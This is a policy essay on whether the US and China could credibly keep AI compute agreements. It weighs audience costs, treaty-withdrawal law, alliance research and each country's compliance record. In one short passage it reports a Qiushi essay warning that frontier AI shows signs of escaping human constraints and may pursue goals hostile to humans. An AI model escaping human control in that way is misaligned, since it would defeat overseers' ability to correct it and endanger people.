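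China is therefore probably a hybrid, and Weeks counted hybrids with a personalist element as personalist. If that is right, the theory predicts that Xi would face few consequences at home for breaking his word. His very public reversal on zero-Covid fits this prediction. He defended the policy at the Party congress in October 2022, then dropped it in December after street protests. The protests may well have influenced him, but no rival seems to have used the reversal against him.

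Outsiders could be wrong about this, since plots against leaders are secret until they succeed. But if American negotiators can't see that Xi's colleagues might remove him, the possibility doesn't make his promises more credible to them.

### Protests as a signal

Chinese leaders can show foreigners that they are under pressure by letting people protest. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), Jessica Chen Weiss (a different scholar from Jessica Weeks) points out that anti-foreign protests are risky for an authoritarian government, and that suppressing them also does it harm. A crowd outside an embassy can turn on its own government if the government backs down, so allowing the protest signals resolve, while stopping it suggests that the government wants room to compromise.

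Beijing has allowed some nationalist protests and stopped others. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, it let crowds throw stones at the US embassy. In 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, it kept protesters off the streets. Weiss (2016), in *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*, reports that the authorities also suppressed protests against Vietnam in 2014, although rioters in Vietnam had killed several Chinese workers.

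Foreign experts pay attention to such signals. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 of them in countries including Japan, India and Australia about an imaginary crisis with China. They gave their views before and after Beijing, in the scenario, issued a public threat, led a wave of online outrage and permitted demonstrations. A large majority considered Chinese public opinion significant, and the experts came to think China was more likely to use force and less likely to back down.

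Protests can show that a government would find it hard to back down, but a compute cap needs a different signal because Washington would want to know that Beijing wasn't cheating. The Chinese public won't protest to keep Alibaba below 10²⁵ FLOP. Censorship of the cap's critics might be a more useful signal. If nationalists attacked the cap as a humiliation and censors silenced them, American officials could take that as modest evidence that Beijing wanted the deal.

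### What Chinese citizens punish

In 2014, Li and Chen repeated Tomz's invasion experiment in China with 3,261 adults from an online panel, who were younger, better educated and more urban than the Chinese population. The table shows how much backing down raised disapproval, in percentage points, alongside Tomz's American results.

| What the government did before backing down | United States | China |
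|---|---|---|
| threatened to use force | 16 | 12 |
| made a show of force | 16 | 7.5 |
| used force without casualties | 23 | 6.8 |
| used force and suffered casualties | 32 | 13 |

Chinese respondents disliked empty threats nearly as much as Americans did, but their disapproval didn't rise steadily with escalation. Li and Chen suggest that people gave the government some credit for showing strength.

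Li and Chen's second experiment, in 2015, comes closer to testing a broken agreement. They told 2,114 people about a UN peacekeeping mission that China either stayed out of, joined, promised to join and didn't, or joined and then left. Breaking the promise to send troops added 7.3 points to disapproval, and withdrawing troops midway added 10. Of those who disapproved, 62% mentioned damage to China's reputation when asked for their reasons. Asked about promises in general, 78% of respondents said that countries must honour them.

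This is better evidence than most that Chinese citizens care whether their government keeps its word. In the 2014 experiment, the effect was weaker among Party members (6.3 points) than among everyone else (11 points). Li and Chen think this casts doubt on the idea that regime insiders hold leaders to account, but it is weak evidence about insiders because the Party has about 100 million members and very few of them could help to remove Xi.

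Chinese leaders also have good ways to soften the reaction. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) ran two experiments on territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster (vague threats that led to nothing). Approval also rose when the government justified restraint now by promising success later. Weiss and Dafoe also surveyed people as events unfolded and found that approval of the government dipped after each of two US naval patrols through the South China Sea.

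Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested five ways for a leader to make concessions in an imaginary conflict with Japan. Four of them made the concessions more popular: switching from force to economic sanctions, appealing to China's peaceful identity, citing the cost of conflict to its development, and accepting UN mediation. The fifth, backing down under American military threats, made them less popular, especially among nationalists and hawks. China's behaviour fits these results fairly well. Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, argues that China tends to back down when a major clash seems close, while keeping up its heavy rhetoric.

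These studies measure reactions to leaders backing down, mostly in territorial and military disputes, and breaking a compute cap would not be backing down. State media could present the breach as a refusal to let Washington hold China back. If Quek and Johnston's results carry over, Xi might lose more support by signing a cap under American pressure than by abandoning it.

The experiments also told every respondent what the government had promised and what it then did, whereas real Chinese citizens might know neither. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, but China's record of their meeting is short and adds little detail.

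### Breaking the cap on purpose

If Xi himself decided to break the cap, the people who would normally catch a mayor hiding a training run would be working for him. He could assign the run to a military laboratory, which answers to a separate chain of command, and the civilian ministry that kept the chip register might never hear of it. An employee who told a journalist would risk prison for revealing state secrets. If American intelligence discovered the run and Washington announced it, Beijing could censor the news or dismiss it as slander. Even if Chinese citizens would be furious about a broken promise, their anger can't deter a breach they never hear about.

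China's incentive to cheat may also grow. Critics of *A Narrow Path* argue that China has more reason to comply while it needs foreign technology than it will once it can make its own advanced chips. In June 2026, Yang Jianlei admitted in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* that China still had not fundamentally ended its dependence on foreign suppliers for high-end training chips.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a secret run would gain Beijing 10, that foreigners have a 50% chance of finding it, and that China would lose 30 from their response. The expected loss is 15, so Beijing keeps the cap. If 20 of those 30 came from losing access to foreign chips, and China no longer needs them, the expected loss falls to 5 and Beijing would gain more than it expects to lose by breaking the cap.

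This argument assumes that Washington has a supply of chips to cut off, but it already withholds its best ones, and China has turned away many of those it was allowed to buy. The threat would be stronger if the agreement first let China buy more, but the extra chips would also make it easier for China to cheat. American negotiators would have to judge which effect was larger.

### What foreigners could do about it

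The most obvious consequence would be American retaliation. If the United States caught China exceeding the cap, it could lift the cap on its own companies. China would then lose the American restraint it had bargained for and would be racing against a country with a lead and better access to chips. This threat doesn't depend on public anger in either country. It is greatest when China is furthest behind and would weaken if China caught up, because China would then have less to fear from an open race.

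The United States could also respond with tariffs or sanctions, and try to persuade its allies to join. These would hurt China, which depends heavily on exports. But allies would want proof, and American intelligence agencies might be reluctant to reveal how they had found a hidden data centre. The Chinese public also does not always reward a confrontation. *Harnessing the Masses*, a doctoral dissertation on Chinese opinion in international conflicts, finds that support for hawkish policies can dwindle, giving leaders a reason to back down.

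Breaking an AI agreement could also damage China's reputation, particularly in developing countries, where it presents itself as a champion of fair rules for AI. In 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, so a proven breach would embarrass it. But if the United States accused China of a breach without proof and China denied it, many of those governments would see no reason to take sides, and the accusation might do little harm.

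### Fear of the technology itself

All of those consequences depend on someone finding out that China broke its promise. But if Chinese leaders thought a very large training run might produce an AI they couldn't control, they would have a reason not to start one even in perfect secrecy.

An essay in *Qiushi* (November 2026), the Party's main theory journal, is the best recent evidence that some of China's leaders may think so. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. It argues that no country could manage such risks alone. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

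The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worried researchers at Anthropic.

But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. It blames unnamed countries for destroying trust with unilateral export controls, and says this has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Its remedies, which *Qiushi*'s website republished on 27 November, include safety red lines, human control of AI, room for industry to experiment, and computing power for developing countries. The essay recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and a compute cap would be far more sensitive than either.

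Others in China sound less worried. In his June article, Yang called panic about machines replacing humans a misunderstanding and described AI as a tool without a mind of its own. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but think much less about AI far beyond it.

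Fear would also be a stronger reason to keep some caps than others. Companies have already trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP without disaster, so a leader would have little reason to fear exceeding a cap at that level. A cap at 10²⁷ might be closer to whatever level Xi considers dangerous. But fear can also give a leader a reason to break a cap. A leader who believes that advanced AI could decide who dominates the world may be more afraid of an American laboratory building it first than of losing control of a Chinese system.

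### The same test for an American president

An American president would find it harder than Xi to hide a breach, because reporters and the opposition would be eager to expose it. The Constitution also bars Trump from another elected term, so if a breach took five years to come out, a successor would face the retaliation. Xi has no term limit and might still be in office to face it himself.

Beijing can retaliate by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals, which American manufacturers need, though it can't withhold advanced chips from the United States. It restricted rare-earth exports during the 2025 tariff dispute. Trump has also warned about the technology, saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super". His warning was less detailed than the one in *Qiushi*, but it came from the president himself.

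## Which country's commitments have lasted?

Neither country has a clearly better record, but they tend to let their partners down in different ways. American presidents leave agreements openly, including some less than five years old that the Senate never approved. China rarely leaves an agreement, but it has delivered much less than it promised on trade and hacking without admitting the shortfall.

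A country's record is most useful for predicting whether it would keep a compute cap if its earlier promises were hard to keep. Many weren't, which also makes it harder to tell from statistics whether democracies are more reliable.

### The rule of law and the IMF

Governments that accept Article VIII of the treaty that established the International Monetary Fund (IMF) promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade, and outsiders can check every year whether they comply. If a local importer owes a Japanese supplier yen, for example, the government must let the importer buy yen. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent, and the promise becomes hard to keep when the country is running out of foreign currency.

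Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, recorded whether countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments anyway in each year from 1982 to 1995. Simmons then separated the effect of democracy from that of the rule of law, which a firm that advises investors had scored on a six-point scale using such things as strong courts and orderly succession. Democracy made no measurable difference, but a country scoring 5.7 on the rule of law was about 45 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than an otherwise similar country scoring 2.3.

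Elections, which are central to the usual case for American credibility, therefore seem not to have mattered here. But the United States also has strong courts, and it had a perfect record up to 1997. So did Saudi Arabia, which has no elected parliament. China was among the violators, but it had accepted Article VIII only in December 1996, so it had barely a year's record. (Simmons counted restrictions as violations even if the IMF had temporarily approved them.)

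Countries with more capable bureaucracies were more likely to break the promise, probably because rationing foreign currency takes competent officials. A compute cap could have the same problem, because a government that can find every large cluster and direct its use is well placed both to enforce the cap and to organise a secret training run.

Simmons thinks investors did the most to enforce Article VIII, because the IMF rarely punished anyone and governments feared losing business to more reliable neighbours. A compute cap would have no investors to enforce it, and many of the people with money in AI would be glad to see it fail. A reputation for obeying the law might therefore protect a cap less than it protected Article VIII.

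### Allies that stay and allies that fight

Research on military alliances tests reliability more directly, but the results depend heavily on what researchers count. In 1980 the political scientist Alan Sabrosky found that states honoured only 27% of their alliances when war broke out. Twenty years later, Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues checked what each treaty required and found that states had honoured about 75%.

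Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, found that democracies were less likely than other states to help when their allies went to war. Democracies' alliances do last longer, but they questioned the common assumption that a lasting alliance is a reliable one, since an alliance can last for decades simply because nobody attacks. They attributed their finding to changing majorities, since the coalition in power when war breaks out may not be the one that made the promise. Other researchers, who checked whether states did what their treaties specifically required, have mostly found that democracies break them less often.

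A compute cap resembles a long peacetime alliance in that governments would have to keep it every day, usually without a crisis. But it could also face something like an ally's call to war, if one country came to believe that a single very large training run would put it permanently ahead. That country's record of compliance in quiet years would give the other side little evidence of whether it would keep the cap then.

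Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. When a new leader drew support from different groups at home than the previous leader had, non-democracies became more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date. The change had no effect in democracies.

This suggests that a change of party in the White House threatens a commitment less than it appears to, which should reassure Beijing a little. It also gives Washington little reason to worry about an ordinary succession in China. Every Chinese leader since 1949 has come from the Communist Party, so the kind of change that ended alliances elsewhere has been rare. The greater risk would come from an upheaval inside the Party.

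Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found the same steadiness among democracies in sanctions and in votes at the United Nations, but trade seems to be an exception. A leader with new supporters was more likely to change trade policy in democracies and non-democracies alike. A compute cap would raise or lower the profits of particular companies, as a trade deal does, so the results on alliances are probably less reassuring for Beijing.

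### Did the promise change anything?

Governments tend to promise what they already mean to do, so compliance statistics look better than they should. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with their treaties but warned against drawing conclusions about policy from this.

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Von Stein reanalysed Simmons's data with this problem in mind. Between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not. Taken at face value, accepting Article VIII cut restrictions by 50 percentage points. Simmons had already allowed for economic conditions, which reduced the effect to about 18 points for a country that had lifted its restrictions a year earlier. By the sixth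 year after a country lifted them, accepting Article VIII made almost no difference.

Von Stein noticed that most of the improvement came before countries signed. About four years before acceptance, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. From then on they behaved much like countries that had already signed. One reason is that IMF officials encouraged governments to accept Article VIII once they had removed their restrictions.

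Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, comparing the two groups won't show whether it works. Governments that accepted Article VIII may have had more political will to keep payments open, which nobody can measure directly. After adjusting statistically for such hidden differences, von Stein found that the promise itself did little to constrain governments.

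If governments sign only what they intend to do, a signature still shows the other side their intentions. The danger is that a government signs for another reason. China might accept a cap to get more Nvidia chips, for example, or an American president might sign to have a successful summit. The other side could then learn little from that government's record of keeping promises it liked.

### Why a president can usually leave alone

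The US Constitution explains how to make a treaty but not how to end one. For most of the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress usually ended treaties together. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), William McKinley was the first president to act alone, when he cancelled parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland in 1899. Over the next century, it became normal for presidents to do so.

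*Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) gave the Supreme Court its best chance to decide whether a president can end a treaty without Congress's consent. Beijing wanted the United States to end its defence treaty with Taiwan, and President Carter had decided to do so as part of recognising the Beijing government. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed their consent. The Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right, and the treaty ended. Four justices thought politicians should resolve the dispute, and a fifth thought Congress had not yet properly confronted the president.

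Members of Congress sued again when President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and a district court dismissed that case too. The usual legal view now is that a president can withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty without Congress's consent if the treaty permits withdrawal and Congress hasn't forbidden it.

In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues that *Goldwater* settled nothing about the president's power to end agreements and that courts could now hear such a case. He proposes a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement would take roughly as much consent from Congress as joining it. No American court has adopted the rule. China's 1990 treaty law contains a version of it, requiring withdrawal to follow the same procedure as joining, but this would hardly restrain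 China's leaders, who can count on the legislature to approve.

Congress has begun to resist presidents who leave treaties on their own. In 2019 it required the president to give it 120 days' notice before leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory. President Trump withdrew in 2020 without giving that notice, and the Justice Department argued that Congress could not place any limit on the president's power to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service believes this was the first time the executive branch had publicly made that claim. In 2023 Congress passed the first law forbidding a president to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. It applies to the treaty that created NATO.

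Congress could write a similar ban into a compute agreement. Courts might be more willing to hear a dispute over it than they were in 1979, because the Supreme Court said in 2012 that judges should decide cases in which a president defies a statute on constitutional grounds. But whoever sued would still have to show that leaving the agreement had harmed them personally. The companies subject to the cap would have no reason to sue, and a safety group that feared an AI disaster would find it hard to show an injury different from everyone else's.

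Putting the cap in a statute would give it some protection even without such a ban. If a president left the agreement, companies would still have to obey the statute until Congress changed it, unless it said that the limit ended with the agreement. The president could, however, stop enforcing it.

### Four American exits

The first Trump administration withdrew from at least 12 major agreements, according to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023), and the Senate had approved five of them. The table lists four of the best-known American withdrawals, including one by President Bush.

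| Agreement | Legal form in the United States | American participation | Notice required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Article II treaty | 1972–2002 | six months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Article II treaty | 1988–2019 | six months |
| Iran nuclear deal | political commitment | 2015–2018 | none |
| Paris Agreement | executive agreement, not sent to the Senate | 2016–2020 and 2021–2026 | one year |

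The ABM Treaty stopped Washington and Moscow from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. In December 2001 Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw, because he wanted such a defence against countries like North Korea. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. He had decided that the limit's disadvantages for the United States outweighed its benefits, and a future president might decide the same about a compute cap. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, another nuclear treaty.

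Trump had a stronger case for leaving the INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned missile, and its NATO allies later agreed. Trump also objected that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build any number of these missiles. Leaving a treaty that the other side has broken is hardly evidence of bad faith, though a partner might worry about how Washington would decide that a breach had occurred.

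The American withdrawal from the Iran deal is harder to defend. Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the main limits. Trump withdrew anyway in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the limits about a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* explains that American law allowed the withdrawal even if it violated international law.

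Defenders of the US exit from the Iran nuclear deal can point out that Iran had fair warning. In March 2015, before the negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Obama could not have won the two-thirds Senate vote needed for a treaty, so he made the deal in a form his successor could easily undo.

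Obama also joined the Paris Agreement on climate change without Senate approval. Trump left, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Opponents blame these reversals on Obama's failure to get the country's settled consent. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we’ll always have Paris* argues that because Obama and Biden called Paris an executive agreement, Trump had no obvious way to stop a later president from rejoining.

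The two treaties that the Senate approved lasted about 30 years each, while none of the other periods of membership lasted more than five years. A president who wanted a compute cap to last would therefore have good reason to involve Congress. But four agreements are a small sample, and the Senate approves treaties that have support in both parties, which would probably last longer whatever their legal form.

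Senate approval doesn't guarantee that a commitment will last, either. In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave the 1992 UN climate convention, which underlies the Paris Agreement and which the Senate had approved unanimously. In *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, Nevitt and Patel (2026) think that a later president could rejoin based on the 1992 vote. They call such reversals "climate whiplash" and think they damage American credibility. A compute cap would be even more vulnerable to reversals, because a president who restored the cap couldn't undo training runs completed under a predecessor.

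The United States has famously left some agreements, but it has also kept some demanding promises. It stayed within the limits of New START until the treaty expired in February 2026. It went more than 30 years without a nuclear test after 1992, even though the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty. By July 2023 it had destroyed its declared chemical weapons, at great expense and 11 years after the deadline. NATO has survived every change of president since 1949.

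### Reversals on AI

American AI policy has changed much faster than American arms control. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of chips and model weights, lasted about four months. Two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

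Neither policy was a promise to China, so dropping them broke no commitment. The Trump administration also had reasons for dropping them, including complaints from American companies and from friendly countries that the rule treated as second-class customers. But the 2023 order shows how a reporting commitment could fail. If Biden had promised to send Beijing summaries of large training runs and had relied on the order to collect the information, the next president could have quickly cut it off by revoking the order.

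The US policies that survived had support in both parties or were useful to the new administration. Trump kept the general policy of restricting China's access to advanced chips, though he loosened and tightened the details. The government's AI Safety Institute also continued under a new name, CAISI.

The two governments opened a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump took office, the State Department post disappeared and the Geneva talks lapsed.

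Asia Society and R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* both criticise the choice of diplomats over technical experts, at least on the Chinese side. But China has let talks lapse too, suspending nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

The Lima understanding lasted longer than the talks, and the Shenzhen pledge on military AI extended the same idea two years later. The understanding may have lasted because neither country seems to have wanted a computer to launch its nuclear weapons, so neither had to give anything up.

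### What China promised and delivered

China's promises to the United States are harder to judge, because Beijing seldom announces that it has stopped keeping one. There is enough evidence to try to judge them on four subjects.

In September 2015 Xi and Obama promised each other that their countries would not hack companies to steal secrets for the benefit of their own businesses. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying on governments. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It reported that the number of networks they were breaking into fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

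FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. As with Article VIII, much of the change came before the commitment, so the promise cannot explain all of it. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was also reorganising the army and its hackers. Some groups may have become better at hiding.

The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing companies' secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. The United States also runs an enormous hacking operation, as China's defenders point out, but the promise concerned theft for commercial gain, which Washington says it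 doesn't do.

China's purchase pledge in the Phase One trade deal of January 2020 is its easiest promise to measure. China agreed to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at its 2017 rate. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that this required purchases of $502.4 billion. China bought $288.8 billion, or 57%. At the 2017 rate it would have bought about $302 billion, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion.

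China can fairly say that the pandemic began within weeks of the signing, that travel and tourism collapsed, and that Boeing could not deliver its grounded 737 MAX. Many economists had thought the targets unrealistic from the start. China did better with farm products, reaching 83% of the target. In autumn 2025 it made a smaller promise, to buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans, which American officials said it had fulfilled by January 2026.

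China missed its Phase One targets despite Beijing's power over companies, though the same power stopped companies from buying Nvidia chips they badly wanted. Beijing seems to find it easier to forbid purchases than to create demand. A compute cap is mostly a prohibition, so China is probably more capable of keeping one than the Phase One shortfall suggests.

**Trade rulings.** China has generally responded when it has lost a case at the World Trade Organization. James Bacchus and two colleagues at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reviewed its record in 2018. They found that China had taken some step towards opening its market in 21 of 22 completed disputes. The complaining country had not pursued the other one.

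But some of those steps were small. In 2012 a WTO panel ruled that China was discriminating against foreign companies that process card payments. China changed the rule and said the following year that it had complied, but it did not license Mastercard's joint venture to process payments in yuan until November 2023.

The American record isn't obviously better. In 2000 a WTO panel ruled that the United States was breaking its obligations by letting many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying for it, and Congress has left the law in place. The United States has also blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from becoming final by appealing to this body, which has no judges. China, unlike the United States, joined a substitute appeals system in 2020.

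China has not withdrawn from any major arms-control treaty it has joined. These treaties include the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined in 1992, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which many foreign inspectors have entered its chemical plants. China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996, though it never ratified the test-ban treaty.

In February 2026 the United States accused China of a small secret nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it. The organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test, but a very small explosion could escape notice. Anyone trying to enforce a low compute cap would face the same problem, with neutral experts unable to be sure whether the accusation or the denial was true.

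The most encouraging case for Washington is China's promise to limit its nuclear work in Iran. In October 1997, before a summit with President Clinton, China agreed to cancel a uranium-conversion plant it had planned to build for Iran and to start no new nuclear projects there. By most accounts it kept its word, even though this did some harm to its relations with Iran and to its own nuclear industry. China also benefited, because Clinton then allowed American companies to sell it nuclear technology, which it wanted.

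China kept a similar promise about missiles less well. In November 2000 it said it would not help other countries build ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The United States has since repeatedly sanctioned Chinese companies and traders for selling missile parts. In 2014 it charged a businessman, Li Fangwei, with using a network of front companies to hide sales connected to Iran's missile programme. Beijing may have been unable or unwilling to control such sellers, and outsiders found it hard to tell which.

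China has never accepted a limit on how many nuclear weapons it can have, in these treaties or any other, and its arsenal has grown quickly since 2020. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted limits on their most important weapons and kept to many of them for years. China's good record on arms control therefore comes mostly from promises that did not restrict its military plans, as a compute cap might.

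### Open exits and hidden breaches

R Street cites two old treaties to warn against any binding AI agreement with China. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving, and R Street argues that the other countries had spent years planning their navies around limits Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history.

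Japan's exit was the less harmful of the two because its rivals could see it coming. The treaty required two years' notice, and the US Congress had already authorised a large programme of new warships in 1934. The Soviet germ-weapons programme was secret, so other countries could not respond until they learned of it. A compute cap would count operations or chips, which are fairly close equivalents to a battleship's tonnage, and large computing sites are much easier to find than germ laboratories. R Street compares AI to germ weapons because it thinks AI has nothing like tonnage to measure. That comparison is more convincing for a low cap that a small hidden cluster could break.

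The American exits resemble Japan's in that they were open. Russia and Iran knew Washington had left, and both responded. China's failures on hacking and missile parts were far less serious than the Soviet Union's, but they were similar in that Beijing kept saying it was complying. Chinese provincial officials can also hide breaches of their own, as they did with Bitcoin and CFC-11.

China has also reinterpreted an agreement without leaving it. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, it promised that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms and separate system for 50 years after 1997. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the treaty a historical document with no practical significance. Since 2021 Britain has said China is in continuing breach of it. China replies that it has respected Hong Kong's system and that the city is none of Britain's business.

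A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why hidden breaches matter. Suppose a country gains a month's lead for every month it trains above the cap while its rival holds back. If Washington left openly but without notice, and Beijing needed three months to restart its largest training runs, Washington would gain three months. If Beijing cheated for five years before anyone noticed, it would gain 60 months.

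Suppose there is a 50% chance that the United States leaves the agreement and a 5% chance that China cheats. On average, China would lose 1.5 months from the American exit and the United States would lose 3 months from the Chinese breach, so the less likely failure would cause twice the average loss. But if the United States discovered the breach after six months, its average loss would fall to 0.3 months, and the American exit would cause the larger loss.

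## Which compute commitments could each country keep, and how could an agreement allow for the difference?

Both countries could probably start reporting large training runs to each other, and register most of their biggest chip stocks, within a year of agreeing to do so. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would be much harder to keep. The United States might never pass the law it needs, and China could break the cap without anyone abroad finding out.

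Negotiators can write terms that reduce both dangers. Each term costs something, however, and most of them favour one country.

### Three promises in two systems

One possible agreement would require each government to tell the other about every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A second would cap each training run at 10²⁵ FLOP. A third would require each government to register every stock of chips equivalent to at least 1,000 H100s.

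Neither government has published a plan for any of these commitments, so everything in the table is inference, including the choice of agency. The times run from signature to the first reports, limits or registrations.

| Promise | Country | Who would act, and on what basis | Time needed | Likeliest failure | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | United States | Commerce Department, under the Defense Production Act | 2–6 months | a new president revokes the order | Beijing, at once |
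| Report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | China | CAC, by notice to developers | 1–3 months | the reports omit a military or state-backed run | American intelligence, perhaps years later |
| Cap runs at 10²⁵ FLOP | United States | Commerce Department, under a new act of Congress | 1–3 years | Congress never passes the act | everyone |
| Cap runs at 10²⁵ FLOP | China | NDRC, on the Party leadership's orders | weeks for the biggest companies, 1–2 years for the rest | leaders secretly exempt a laboratory | possibly nobody |
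| Register stocks of 1,000 H100s or more | United States | Commerce Department, under the Defense Production Act and later a statute | 3–9 months | owners move or rent out chips and don't update the register | auditors with sales records |
| Register stocks of 1,000 H100s or more | China | NDRC, with customs data | 2–6 months for lawful stocks | owners don't declare smuggled chips | American investigators, for some of the chips |

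Reporting is the easiest promise for the United States to keep because the government has required it before. President Biden's order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start demanding reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, takes the order as proof that officials can run such a system, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to cheat. A new order would take a little longer because the two countries would have to agree on what a report contains.

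The Defense Production Act bars officials from disclosing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. A president would find it awkward to claim that withholding OpenAI's training plans from China would do so. The government would therefore probably send Beijing dates and totals without the names.

China's Cyberspace Administration already reviews AI models before their public launch, but its rules exempt research, so it would need to issue a new notice to require reports on training runs. That needn't take long. Officials have already questioned leading developers about their chip orders and could ask the same companies about their training runs. The reports would be hard to check. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months needs about 30,000 H100s and 30 megawatts of power, so satellite images could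 reveal the building but not what the chips inside were doing.

Biden's order and a Californian bill that the state's governor vetoed both used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties from 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed his order would have taken about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. A reporting threshold of 10²⁵ would cover much more training than one of 10²⁶, and it would not be much harder to keep, because reporting doesn't stop anyone from training a model.

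### The cap

Any estimate of how long an American cap would take is mostly a guess about Congress. Congress approved the SALT I Interim Agreement four months after Nixon signed it, but that agreement bound only the government. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide because it also required inspections of private companies. The Senate consented to it in April 1997, more than four years after the United States signed it, and Congress passed the implementing law 18 months later.

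AI legislation has been moving slowly too. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), a power that would be useful to an agency enforcing a cap. But the Senate draft would also override state AI laws, and the House draft by Trahan and Obernolte would do so for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A cap attached to either bill could therefore fail because of a dispute over state law that is unrelated to China.

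If Congress passed a cap, the United States would probably keep it as long as the law stood. Few companies could break it, and their employees talk to reporters, so a violation would probably become public.

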